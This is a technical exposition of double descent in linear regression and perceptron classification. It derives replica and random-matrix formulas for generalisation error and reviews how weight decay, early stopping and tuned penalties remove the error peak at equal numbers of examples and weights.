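The rest of the error is variance, the scatter of students trained on different data sets. Every training example pushes on every weight, with a force equal to the remaining miss r/(1+χ) times an input component. The misses on new examples have variance σ² + e and the input components have variance 1/N. The P pushes on one weight therefore add up to a random force with variance α(σ² + e)/(1+χ)². The weight responds with a shift χ times as large, which gives

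variance = αχ²(σ² + e)/(1+χ)².

The label noise σ² appears in this formula together with the student's own error e. When the student has some weights wrong, its misses on the examples contain errors from those weights, and these disturb all the other weights in the same way as label noise. Let

g = αχ²/(1+χ)²

be the strength of this feedback. One unit of squared error on the examples produces g units of squared error in the weights, which produce g² more, and so on. The series 1 + g + g² + … adds up to 1/(1−g), which explains the denominator of the error formula.

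The error can diverge only if g reaches 1. From the equation for χ, αχ/(1+χ) equals 1 − γχ, so

g = (1 − γχ) · χ/(1+χ).

With a positive penalty, both factors are below 1, so g is below 1 at every load. As γ goes to zero, g tends to α when α is below 1 and to 1/α when α is above 1. It therefore reaches 1 only at α = 1 in the limit of no penalty.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, write the same result more compactly. With σ_w² = 1 and κ = γ(1+χ), their formula is

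e = (κ² + σ²α)/((κ + α)² − α).

The quantity κ acts as an effective penalty. In classical statistics, with many examples for each weight, ridge regression multiplies the teacher's weights by α/(α + γ) on average. When N and P are comparable, the factor is α/(α + κ), and κ is always larger than γ. Loureiro calls this effect a self-induced regularisation. If there are fewer examples than weights, it persists even as the actual penalty γ goes to zero, with κ tending to 1 − α. Otherwise, κ tends to zero with γ.

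### Taking the penalty to zero

Multiplying out the equation for χ gives a quadratic,

γχ² + (γ + α − 1)χ − 1 = 0,

whose positive root is the response. The behaviour as γ goes to zero depends on the sign of α − 1.

Above α = 1, the response stays finite and tends to 1/(α−1). The bias vanishes because γχ goes to zero, and g tends to 1/α. The excess error is

e = σ²/(α−1).

The teacher's variance σ_w² has disappeared because, with more examples than weights, ordinary least squares gets every weight right on average, and the only error comes from fitting the noise. The corresponding training error is σ²(1 − 1/α), which agrees with the formula of Li and Goldenfeld.

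Below α = 1, χ goes to infinity, since nothing but the penalty holds the student in place along the directions that the examples do not cover. The product γχ stays finite and tends to 1 − α, and g tends to α. The excess error is

e = σ_w²(1−α) + σ²α/(1−α),

and the training error is zero.

The term σ_w²(1−α) is the squared length of the part of the teacher that lies outside the P directions covered by the examples. It is the sum of a squared bias, σ_w²(1−α)², and a variance, σ_w²α(1−α). The variance exists even without label noise, because different training sets cover different directions. Canatar and colleagues point out that this noise-free variance is largest at α = ½ and does not diverge.

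The term σ²α/(1−α) comes from the noise. The minimum-norm solution is linear in the labels, so it is the sum of the shortest vector that fits the teacher's noise-free labels and the shortest vector that fits the noise alone. The noise term is the squared length of the second vector divided by the number of weights. Bollé, Kühn and van Mourik's capacity calculation implies the same length for random labels, and this length grows without limit as α approaches 1.

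If the labels contain no noise, the excess error falls linearly with α from σ_w² to zero at α = 1 and stays at zero for larger α, with no peak. Krogh and Hertz (1992), in *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, describe this as a phase transition from imperfect to perfect generalisation.

With noise, the transition also appears in the energy. As γ goes to zero, the lowest energy per weight is zero up to α = 1 and ½σ²(α−1) beyond it. Its slope jumps from zero to ½σ² at α = 1, beyond which the student can no longer fit the noise exactly. Canatar and colleagues classify such a jump in the first derivative as a first-order phase transition. Any positive penalty smooths out the jump.

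A positive penalty also keeps the error finite at α = 1. For small γ, χ is roughly 1/√γ there, and the excess error is approximately σ²/(2√γ). With σ_w² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the full formula gives an excess error of 0.95 at γ = 0.01 and 9.9 at γ = 0.0001.

### The curve for a signal-to-noise ratio of 5

Take the minimum-norm student with σ_w² = 1 and σ² = 0.2. The formulas give these values:

| Load α | Overlap with teacher R | Squared length of student q | Excess error e | Training error |
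|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 1.90 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 20.8 | 19.8 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 0.002 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.018 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.100 |

The student's overlap with the teacher rises in proportion to α up to the threshold and then stays at 1. Near the peak, the student keeps what it has learned about the teacher but adds a long component that fits the noise. At α = 0.99 the student's squared length is about 21 times the teacher's, and almost all of the excess is error.

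Between α = 0.8 and α = 1.2, the trained student predicts worse than a student that always predicts zero. At other noise levels, this range runs from 1 − σ²/σ_w² to 1 + σ²/σ_w². Reducing the label noise narrows the range, but the error still diverges at α = 1.

With few examples, the error first falls, because each example reveals more of the teacher than it adds in noise. The slope of the curve below α = 1 is

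de/dα = −σ_w² + σ²/(1−α)².

It is zero at

α = 1 − σ/σ_w, where e = 2σσ_w − σ².

This minimum lies at a positive load only if the signal-to-noise ratio σ_w²/σ² exceeds 1. At lower ratios, the error rises from the first examples until α = 1 and then falls, so the curve has a peak and a single descent. At these ratios, ignoring the data gives a lower error unless α exceeds 1 + σ²/σ_w². Canatar and colleagues extended the condition to positive penalties, where it also separates curves that dip before the peak from curves that only rise to it.

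At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the minimum lies at α ≈ 0.55 with e ≈ 0.69. For a student with 100 weights, this means 55 examples. Adding more examples then makes its predictions worse, and the error returns to 0.69 only at about 130 examples. It keeps falling after that, roughly as σ²/α when α is large.

### What physicists computed in the early 1990s

Bordelon and colleagues write that Hertz, Krogh and Thorbergsson were the first to study this problem and noted the transition at α = 1. Dunmur contrasts the approach of Hertz and colleagues, which uses the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, with the replica approach that Györgyi and Tishby introduced for learning a rule and that Seung and colleagues developed further.

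Krogh and Hertz calculated the error throughout training as well as at its end. They found that when the labels are noisy, the error starts to rise after a finite training time, and that a weight decay equal to the noise variance suppresses the rise.

They also added noise to the training process. Random disturbances of the weights were especially harmful below α = 1, where the error kept growing with time unless weight decay limited it. The replica result e + χ/β explains this. Below the threshold, χ is approximately (1−α)/γ for a small penalty, so a noisy student without weight decay has no finite final error, because its weights keep drifting through the space of exact solutions. Above the threshold, χ tends to 1/(α−1), and the same noise does only limited harm.

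Dunmur carried out the replica calculation for noisy labels and weight decay, partly in a 1993 article with David Wallace. It uses the same quantities as above, the length of the student and its overlap with the teacher. Dunmur's plots include several strengths of weight decay at the noise variance of 0.2 used in the table. The results confirm that the best weight decay is proportional to the noise.

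Dunmur also let the linear student learn from a nonlinear teacher. The student then behaves as if the teacher were linear, with a rescaled strength and additional label noise that comes from the part of the rule the student cannot express. The error can therefore peak even when every label is correct. Canatar and colleagues found the same effect in kernel regression, where components of the target that the kernel cannot represent act as noise.

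Seung and colleagues wanted a broader theory of learning curves for many kinds of network, and used the perceptron to test approximations. According to Advani and colleagues, Seung's paper and one by LeCun, Kanter and Solla (1991) had already given the error of the minimum-norm solution. Seung and colleagues also found that a higher temperature can reduce the generalisation error for unrealizable rules. This has no counterpart in ridge regression, where the formula e + χ/β always increases with temperature.

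### Why the replica answer is reliable for ridge regression

This derivation takes the same non-rigorous steps as Gardner's calculation, including the assumption of replica symmetry.

For ridge regression, replica symmetry follows from the shape of the energy U. With a positive penalty, U is quadratic with a single minimum, the ridge solution, and each copy of the student is that solution plus independent Gaussian scatter. In high dimension, the scatter of each copy is nearly orthogonal to that of any other copy and to the ridge solution. Every pair of copies therefore has almost the same overlap, with fluctuations that vanish as N grows. Bordelon and colleagues give a similar argument for problems with one minimum, and Loureiro cites a proof of the replica-symmetric result for convex problems in general.

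The penalty γ must stay positive until β has gone to infinity, because at γ = 0 and α below 1 the training error is flat in some directions, and the replicas would spread along them without limit. Taking γ to zero at the end selects the minimum-norm solution.

Mathematicians have since derived the error without replicas. The ridge solution has an explicit formula, and its error depends on the random matrix (XXᵀ + γI)⁻¹, so random matrix theory applies directly. Loureiro's lectures credit Noureddine El Karoui (2013) and Lee Dicker (2016) with rigorously treating the case of independent input components and a random teacher. Edgar Dobriban and Stefan Wager extended the theory to correlated inputs in 2018, and Hastie, Montanari and colleagues later covered teachers with fixed weights. Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues proved the result for independent components a different way, by comparing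 the original minimisation with a simpler one.

The limit of zero penalty has an even shorter check. If the inputs are Gaussian, the known average of an inverse Wishart matrix gives the mean excess error at finite size:

e = σ²N/(P − N − 1) for P ≥ N + 2,

e = σ_w²(1 − P/N) + σ²P/(N − P − 1) for P ≤ N − 2.

As N and P grow at a fixed ratio, both expressions tend to the replica results. For σ_w² = 1, σ² = 0.2 and N = 100, they give 2.2 at P = 110 and 2.1 at P = 90, compared with limiting values of 2.0 and 1.9. The error is finite for any single training set, but its mean is infinite when P equals N or differs from it by one, because rare training sets produce very large errors.

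The formula also agrees with simulations. Canatar and colleagues trained linear students with N = 800 on Gaussian inputs, repeated each experiment 15 times, and compared the average error with the formula at several noise levels and penalties. The measured errors followed the predicted curves, including the divergence near α = 1 when there was noise but no penalty.

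## Why the error peaks, and how weight decay and early stopping lower the peak

The replica formula gives the student's total error at each load. Splitting that error by direction in weight space shows that a small share of the directions produces most of the error near the peak at α = 1. The eigenvalues of the N × N matrix XXᵀ identify these directions.

### The eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix

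For a unit vector v, the sum of (v·x^μ)² over the P training inputs measures how much the training set varies along v. The *eigenvectors* of XXᵀ are N perpendicular directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated over the training set, and the *eigenvalue* λ of each direction is the sum for that direction.

For a direction picked in advance, the sum is α on average, because it has P terms with mean 1/N. But the eigenvectors depend on the training set, and some of them are directions that it happens to cover unusually well or badly. For large N, the non-zero eigenvalues follow a density that Marchenko and Pastur derived in 1967:

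ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ), for λ between λ₋ and λ₊,

with edges at

λ₋ = (√α − 1)² and λ₊ = (√α + 1)².

When α is below 1, the P inputs span only P of the N directions, so a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues is exactly zero.

| Load α | Share of zero eigenvalues | Lower edge λ₋ | Upper edge λ₊ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.086 | 2.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0026 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
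| 1.1 | 0 | 0.0024 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 | 5.83 |

At every load except α = 1, a gap separates zero from the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. At α = 1 the gap closes and the density grows as 1/(π√λ) near zero, so non-zero eigenvalues can be arbitrarily small. About 6% of the eigenvalues lie below 0.01.

Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991) obtained the same spectrum in *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, a study of how long a linear network takes to learn. In a conference paper on this work, *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, they compared the formula with simulated matrices of size N = 200, whose eigenvalues already stayed within the predicted edges.

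### How a small eigenvalue magnifies label noise

With one weight and one example, the label is y = w̄x + ε and the student's estimate is y/x = w̄ + ε/x. If x is small, modest noise produces a large error in the weight.

The same thing happens along each eigenvector. For P at least N, the least-squares student differs from the teacher by

w − w̄ = εXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹,

where ε is now the row of P noise values. Along an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ, this difference is ε·(Xᵀv)/λ. The vector Xᵀv lists the components of the P inputs along v, so its squared length is λ. The numerator therefore has variance σ²λ, and the expected squared error along v is

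σ²λ/λ² = σ²/λ.

Averaging over the N directions gives the excess error. Above α = 1, the average of 1/λ over the Marchenko–Pastur density is 1/(α − 1), so the excess error is σ²/(α − 1), which matches the replica result. Below α = 1, the non-zero eigenvalues contribute σ²α/(1 − α). The student never learns the directions with eigenvalue zero, and these add the remaining term of the replica result, σ_w²(1 − α).

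The average of 1/λ depends mostly on the smallest eigenvalues. At α = 1.1, about 16% of the eigenvalues are below 0.1, and they account for about 84% of the excess error. At α = 1 the average diverges. For a student with N = 100 weights trained on 100 examples, the smallest eigenvalue is typically of order 1/N², or 0.0001. With σ² = 0.2, an eigenvalue of that size adds 0.2/(100 × 0.0001) = 20 to the excess error, which is twenty times the error of a student that always predicts zero.

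It also makes the error near the threshold vary widely from one training set to another. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) examines how far the error from a single training set can deviate from the large-N prediction, and finds that small positive eigenvalues can largely determine the probability of an unusually large error.

The error grows as P approaches N from below because fitting the noise takes larger and larger changes in the student's weights. To fit the noise on one label without spoiling the fit to the others, the weights must move along the part of that input that is perpendicular to all the other training inputs. The squared length of this part is about 1 − α, because the other inputs span a fraction α of the N dimensions. Fitting a noise value ε therefore takes a movement with squared length ε²/(1 − α), which is 2ε² at α = 0.5 and 100ε² at α = 0.99. Adding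 up the squared lengths of P such movements and dividing by N gives σ²α/(1 − α) again. Beyond the threshold, the student can no longer fit every noise value, and the extra examples average out the noise.

Without a penalty, the peak is hard to avoid. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proved that label noise adds at least

σ²P/(N + 1 − P) for N ≥ P, and σ²N/(P + 1 − N) for P ≥ N,

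to the expected error. The proof does not need Gaussian inputs or independent components. It even covers inputs that a fixed nonlinear function has transformed first, as long as the resulting N numbers per example almost surely give a matrix of full rank. At P = N the bound is σ²N, so no choice of such inputs can protect an unpenalised student there.

### Slow learning near the threshold

In *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* (1990), Krogh and Hertz used the same spectrum to calculate how a linear student's error changes during training. The inputs were random strings of +1 and −1, the labels had no noise, and the student started with zero weights and learned by gradient descent in continuous time. The difference between student and teacher along each eigenvector is then proportional to e^(−λt), where λ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. With σ_w² = 1, the error at time t is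 the average of e^(−2λt) over all the eigenvalues.

As t goes to infinity, only the directions with eigenvalue zero still contribute to the error, so the noise-free curve has no peak. It equals 1 − α below the threshold and zero above it. Small eigenvalues add no error in this limit because there is no label noise for them to magnify.

They do slow the student down. The slowest direction needs a time of about

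1/λ₋ = 1/(1 − √α)²,

which is 12 at α = 0.5, about 380 at α = 0.9 and about 40,000 at α = 0.99. At α = 1 there is no longest time, and the error falls only as 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as long. Physicists call this *critical slowing down*. It is common near phase transitions, and Krogh and Hertz took it as a sign that α = 1 is one.

Le Cun and colleagues estimated the cost of training in a slightly different way. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size of gradient descent, and the smallest non-zero one sets the number of steps, so the number of passes through the data is about λ₊/λ₋. Multiplying by α, for the length of each pass, gives

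α(1 + √α)²/(1 − √α)².

The amount of computation needed for training diverges at α = 1, has a minimum at α = (1 + √2)² ≈ 5.83 and then grows in proportion to α. They trained linear students with 100 inputs until the error was within 0.001 of its minimum. The training time peaked at α = 1, as predicted, and was shortest between α = 4 and α = 5. They also found that inputs with a non-zero mean produce one additional eigenvalue of order N, which forces a small step size and slows learning in the other directions. Subtracting the mean from each input removes this eigenvalue.

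The spectrum also explains why random disturbances of the weights during training increase the error. Gradient descent pulls the student back along each eigenvector with a force proportional to its eigenvalue λ. Krogh and Hertz found that disturbances of strength T therefore build up to a variance of T/λ. Above the threshold, this adds T/(α − 1) to the error, so the error diverges at α = 1 even when every label is correct.

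Training also never changes the student's initial weights along the zero directions. If the initial weights are random with variance w₀² relative to the teacher's, the final noise-free error below the threshold is (1 + w₀²)(1 − α) instead of 1 − α. Starting with weights as large as the teacher's therefore doubles the final error.

### The best weight decay

A penalty γ replaces XXᵀ with XXᵀ + γI, which has the same eigenvectors and raises every eigenvalue from λ to λ + γ. Learning then takes a time of at most 1/γ in any direction, and leftover initial weights decay away. The expected squared error along an eigenvector becomes

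(γ²σ_w² + σ²λ)/(λ + γ)².

The σ² term comes from the label noise. As λ goes to zero, it reaches a maximum of σ²/(4γ) at λ = γ and then falls to zero, rather than growing without limit. The σ_w² term is the squared bias, the error introduced by limiting the noise term in this way.

To find the best γ, write k for the ratio σ²/σ_w². Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give a short proof, which they credit to Dicker. It splits the error into two parts:

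σ²/(λ + k) + σ_w² λ(γ − k)² / [(λ + k)(λ + γ)²].

Only the part with (γ − k)² depends on the penalty. It is never negative, and it vanishes at

γ = k = σ²/σ_w².

The best penalty is thus the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio. It is the same for every eigenvalue, and therefore for every load and spectrum. Krogh and Hertz showed this in 1991 by setting the derivative of the error to zero, after deriving the value for one particular spectrum.

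It may seem surprising that λ drops out, since poorly covered directions need more protection from noise. They do get more. Along each eigenvector, ordinary least squares gives a noisy measurement of the teacher's component. The component has variance σ_w² and the measurement noise has variance σ²/λ. The best linear estimate multiplies the measurement by the share of the total variance that is signal,

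σ_w²/(σ_w² + σ²/λ) = λ/(λ + σ²/σ_w²).

Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight along each eigenvector of the input covariance by λ/(λ + γ), where λ is the eigenvalue and γ is the penalty. When γ = σ²/σ_w², the ratio of noise variance to weight variance, this factor equals the one that minimizes the expected error in every direction. A single penalty therefore shrinks the weights strongly where λ is small and weakly where it is large.

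At the best penalty the excess error is σ² times the average of 1/(λ + γ), which is σ²χ, with χ the response from the replica calculation. Advani and colleagues write it in closed form:

e = (σ_w²/2) [ 1 − α − γ + √((γ + α − 1)² + 4γ) ].

For σ_w² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the best penalty is 0.2. The table compares it with no penalty, a penalty ten times too small and one ten times too large.

| Load α | e at γ → 0 | e at γ = 0.02 | e at γ = 0.2 | e at γ = 2 |
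|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 1.1 | 2.00 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

At γ = 0.2 the peak is gone, and the error falls steadily as the number of examples grows. The penalty reduces the error most near the threshold and only slightly far from it. The weakest penalty removes most of the peak but leaves a slight bump between α = 0.7 and α = 1.1. The strongest leaves no bump but gives a higher error when data are plentiful.

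Advani and colleagues point out that if the teacher's weights and the noise are Gaussian, no method has a lower average error than ridge regression with the best penalty. In that case, the probability of each possible teacher given the data is proportional to e^(−U/σ²), where U is the penalised energy from the replica calculation, and the ridge solution is the average over those teachers, weighted by this probability.

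However, a penalty cannot supply the information that is missing when there are fewer examples than weights. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) proves that in this case, with noise-free labels, no ridge penalty brings the error below 1 − α times the teacher's squared length. If the teacher has only a few non-zero weights, a generalised penalty that shrinks some weights more than others can bring the error far below this limit, but it must be matched to the teacher.

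Krogh and Hertz found in 1992 that adding fresh random noise to the inputs during training acts on average as a weight decay, even without an explicit penalty. If each input component receives noise of variance s, the expected squared error of a student with fixed weights rises by s(w₁² + … + w_N²), which has the form of a ridge penalty.

### The NetTalk test

Krogh and Hertz expected the same best value of weight decay to hold for a nonlinear network with small errors in its labels. In their 1991 paper they tested weight decay on NetTalk, the task of learning to pronounce English text. Their network had 7 × 26 input units, 40 hidden units and 26 output units, with about 8,400 weights. They trained it on 400 to 5,000 random words from a collection of about 20,000 and tested it on 1,000 others.

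After 300 passes through the training set, the networks with weight decay had a clearly lower squared error on the test words than those without it. The share of wrongly predicted phonemes (speech sounds) was also lower, but by a smaller proportion. Weight decay also reduced the lowest error reached at any point during training, so it helped more than early stopping alone could.

The results shown are for a decay of 0.00008, and values of 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave nearly the same curves. Krogh and Hertz chose these values by trial, without estimating a signal-to-noise ratio for English pronunciation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weight decay helps a nonlinear network on real data, but it does not test the formula for the best decay value.

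### Early stopping

Small eigenvalues are both the most damaging and the slowest to learn, which suggests ending the training before they have had time to do harm. With label noise and zero initial weights, Advani and colleagues give the expected squared error along an eigenvector after a training time t as

σ_w² e^(−2λt) + (σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))².

The unlearned part of the teacher shrinks with time, while the fitted noise grows towards σ²/λ. When λt is small, the noise term is about σ²λt², so noise along a direction with a tiny eigenvalue adds little error until t approaches 1/λ.

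After time t, gradient descent has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the least-squares value along the eigenvector. This equals the best fraction λ/(λ + σ²/σ_w²) at

t = (1/λ) ln(1 + λσ_w²/σ²).

The best stopping time depends on λ, unlike the best penalty, so no single time is ideal for all directions. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the best time is 0.76 for λ = 4 and 1.8 for λ = 1, and it approaches 5 as λ goes to zero. Even at α = 1, where the eigenvalues are most spread out, the best times differ by less than a factor of seven, and one intermediate time works well for nearly all directions.

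At this signal-to-noise ratio, Advani and colleagues found that the best stopping time gave a generalisation error within 3% of that given by the best penalty at every load they examined. The difference was largest near α = 1. They also found that the best stopping time grows roughly as the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, since cleaner labels make longer training worthwhile.

Ali and colleagues compared gradient descent stopped at time t with ridge regression at penalty 1/t, and proved a bound that holds for any training inputs and any teacher. Write u for λt. Early stopping leaves a fraction e^(−u) of the teacher unlearned, while ridge regression leaves 1/(1 + u), which is at least as large. Early stopping lets in a fraction 1 − e^(−u) of the noise, which is at most 1.30 times the fraction u/(1 + u) for ridge regression. The expected squared distance from the teacher is therefore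 at most 1.69 (1.30 squared) times that of ridge regression, at any t. If both methods use their best settings and the error is averaged over teachers with no preferred direction, the factor is at most 1.22.

These averages favour ridge regression, which is the best possible method for Gaussian teachers of this kind. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) extended the comparison to teachers that are stronger in some directions than in others. For these teachers, the error of well-timed early stopping is at most a constant factor larger than that of tuned ridge regression, and in some problems it falls with a faster power of the number of examples.

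### When a tuned penalty removes the peak

The table suggests that more data never raises the error of a student with the best penalty. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved this for Gaussian inputs with independent components of equal variance. Their result holds for every finite N and P, and for each teacher as well as on average.

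The proof uses the formula for the error at the best penalty,

e = (σ²/N) Σᵢ 1/(λᵢ + γ).

A new example x adds the matrix xxᵀ to XXᵀ, which can raise its eigenvalues but never lower them. Since γ = σ²/σ_w² does not depend on P, every term in the sum stays the same or shrinks. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that any penalty larger than the best one gives an error curve without a peak.

They proved a similar result for growing models. The inputs have a fixed, large number of components, and the student receives only a random projection of them onto N dimensions. The part of the teacher outside the projection acts as extra label noise, so the best penalty now changes with N. With the best penalty for each N, a larger model is never worse than a smaller one.

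The proofs assume that all input components have equal variance. In one simulation, Nakkiran and colleagues gave 15 of 30 input components a variance of 10 and the rest a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the error peaked twice as they added examples, first near P = 15 and then at P = 30. With the penalty tuned separately for each P, both peaks disappeared. They conjectured that a tuned penalty always removes such peaks for Gaussian inputs, whatever their correlations.

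Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved the conjecture in the limit of large N and P at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. They considered many unpenalised students, each trained on a random subset of the training set, and averaged the students' weights. They showed that with the best subset size, this average has the same error as ridge regression with the best penalty. For a given subset size, a larger training set improves the average because the subsets overlap less. It also allows larger subsets, while the smaller sizes remain available. The best error therefore cannot rise as the training set grows, and the same holds for tuned ridge regression. The result requires neither Gaussian inputs nor a linear teacher, but it does not cover finite N and P.

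When the amount of noise depends on the input, more data can raise the expected error at small sizes, even with the best penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed an example with two weights. With probability 0.98, the input is (1, 0) and the label is 1. Otherwise the input is (0, 1) and the label is +20 or −20 at random. Going from one training example to two raises the expected error at the best penalty from below 8.157 to above 8.179. This tiny increase occurs because the first weight needs almost no shrinkage and the second needs a great deal, but the same penalty applies to both.

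Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, showed that for any positive penalty per example fixed in advance, there is a noise level and a load at which the error rises with more data. But with a tuned penalty, the error curve has no peak, even if the training and test data come from different distributions.

The best penalty is not always σ²/σ_w², and it can even be negative. The value σ²/σ_w² assumes a teacher with no preferred direction. If the teacher's weights lie mainly along high-variance input directions, the many low-variance directions already act as a penalty on the high-variance ones. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Wu and Xu, 2020) derives conditions under which this built-in penalty is too strong and the best γ is negative. If the training and test distributions match,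 this can happen only when there are fewer examples than weights. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Patil, Du and Tibshirani saw the best penalty fall from 1.03 to −0.48 as they removed the digits 4, 3 and 2 from the test data.

For such teachers, the error of ridge regression can remain above the best possible even when the peak is gone. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) finds that, for large N and P, ridge regression with a tuned penalty is the best continuous rule that shrinks each direction according to its eigenvalue only if the teacher is equally strong, on average, in high-variance and low-variance directions. *Spectral Regularization Beyond Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that for almost every fixed teacher, a second adjustable parameter in the shrinkage rule would reduce the error further.

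Nakkiran and colleagues also tested tuned penalties on images. They trained random-feature models with 500 features on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. As they added training data, the test error peaked when the penalty was too weak but fell steadily when it was well chosen. They then trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Choosing the best weight decay for each width largely removed the peak in test error, but no single value was best for all widths.

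## Yes-or-no labels: which learning rules peak and which do not

In linear regression, the error peaks at α = 1 only if the labels contain noise, which the small eigenvalues magnify. In the case physicists studied first, a teacher provided noiseless labels of +1 or −1. The error of a student trained on them by least squares still peaked.

### The first simulations and the first calculation

In *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, Vallet, Cailton and Réfrégier (1989) fitted yes-or-no labels with the minimum-norm solution. They noticed that the student could classify its training examples very well but new ones rather badly. They attributed this to the spread of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix and proposed two remedies, a linear one and a two-layer perceptron.

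The same three researchers published another paper that year, in *Europhysics Letters*. Loog and colleagues credit it with demonstrating double descent experimentally on artificial data, where the error of the minimum-norm student rose to a peak and fell again as the number of examples grew. The paper also showed that a form of regularisation helps.

Opper, Kinzel, Kleinz and Nehl published the theory a year later in *On the ability of the optimal perceptron to generalise* (1990). They showed that for large N the minimum-norm student improves as soon as the load α moves away from 1 in either direction. They also calculated the curve for the maximal-stability perceptron, the classifier with the widest margin, and found no peak.

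### How a sign acts as a noisy label

Let the teacher's weighted sum be h = w̄·x and its label y = sign(h). With σ_w² = 1, h is a standard Gaussian variable when N is large. The best a linear student can do is to output a multiple ch of this sum. The average of (y − ch)² is smallest at

c = ⟨yh⟩ = ⟨|h|⟩ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80,

so the label splits into a linear part and a remainder:

sign(h) = √(2/π) h + ε.

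The label has variance 1 and the linear part has variance 2/π, so the remainder ε has variance 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36. An input with h = 0.1, close to the teacher's boundary, has a linear part of 0.08 and a remainder of 0.92. An input with h = 2 has a linear part of 1.60, which overshoots the label, and a remainder of −0.60. Least squares penalises this overshoot even though the sign is right.

The input completely determines the remainder ε, but only through h, the input's component along one of the N directions. For Gaussian inputs, ε is independent of the components in the other N − 1 directions, and the choice of c makes it uncorrelated with h. It therefore disturbs the student's weights in those N − 1 directions exactly as independent label noise would. When N is large, the one remaining direction makes no difference.

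In *Dynamics of Training*, Bos and Opper show that the noise variance for a teacher with any output function g is G − H², where G is the average of g(h)² and H is the average of g(h)h. For the sign function, G = 1 and H² = 2/π. They tracked the error throughout training by averaging over teachers, without using replicas. In a simulation with 200 weights, α = 1.5 and a teacher with a steep S-shaped output function, the generalisation error started to rise again partway through training, as their theory predicted, although every label was correct.

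The formulas for linear regression thus carry over, with σ_w² = 2/π and σ² = 1 − 2/π. The signal-to-noise ratio is 2/(π − 2), or about 1.75, and improving the quality of the labels cannot raise it.

### The overlap and the error rate

The error rate of a classifier depends only on the direction of its weight vector. From here on, let R be the cosine of the angle between student and teacher, which is their overlap divided by both lengths. As for any two perceptrons, the student gets a fraction

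E_g = (1/π) arccos R

of new inputs wrong.

According to the replica calculation, the minimum-norm student has on average a fraction α of the linear teacher's weights below the threshold and all of them above it. Here that teacher is √(2/π) w̄, so

(1/N) w·w̄ = α√(2/π) for α < 1, and √(2/π) for α > 1.

The student's squared length per weight is

q = 2α/π + (1 − 2/π) α/(1 − α) for α < 1, and q = 2/π + (1 − 2/π)/(α − 1) for α > 1.

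Squaring the overlap and dividing by q gives

R² = 2α(1 − α)/(π − 2α) for α < 1,

R² = 2(α − 1)/(2α + π − 4) for α > 1.

*Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (Kini and Thrampoulidis, 2020) proves a more general result for labels that are +1 with a probability that rises smoothly with h. When the rise becomes infinitely steep, the formula reduces to the two above. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) proves the replica predictions for classifiers of this kind and reports simulations with 1,000 inputs, whose results were hard to distinguish from the predictions.

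The error rate falls from 0.50 with no data to 0.34 at α = 0.5 and reaches a minimum of 0.334 at α ≈ 0.62. It then rises to 0.50, which is chance level, at α = 1 and falls to 0.21 at α = 2. A student with 100 weights therefore gets a third of new inputs wrong after 62 examples, half after 100, and a third again after about 119.

This peak has a different shape from the one in linear regression. The squared error diverges at α = 1, but the error rate only reaches ½, because a very long weight vector in a useless direction is no worse than guessing. Near the threshold the error rate is about ½ − 0.42√|1 − α|, a sharp cusp that has already fallen to 0.46 at α = 0.99 and 1.01. The error rate also starts to rise later than the squared error, at α ≈ 0.62 instead of 0.24, because the growing length of the student's weight vector affects only the squared error.

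A penalty removes this peak too. Aubin and colleagues searched numerically for the ridge penalty with the lowest error rate and found 0.5708 at every load. The earlier rule for the best penalty, γ = σ²/σ_w², gives

(1 − 2/π)/(2/π) = π/2 − 1 = 0.5708.

That rule minimises the error rate as well as the squared error because, at this penalty, ridge regression shrinks the weights along every eigenvector by the best possible factor. No other set of factors has a lower squared error, even after the whole vector is rescaled, so none can give a better direction and hence a lower error rate.

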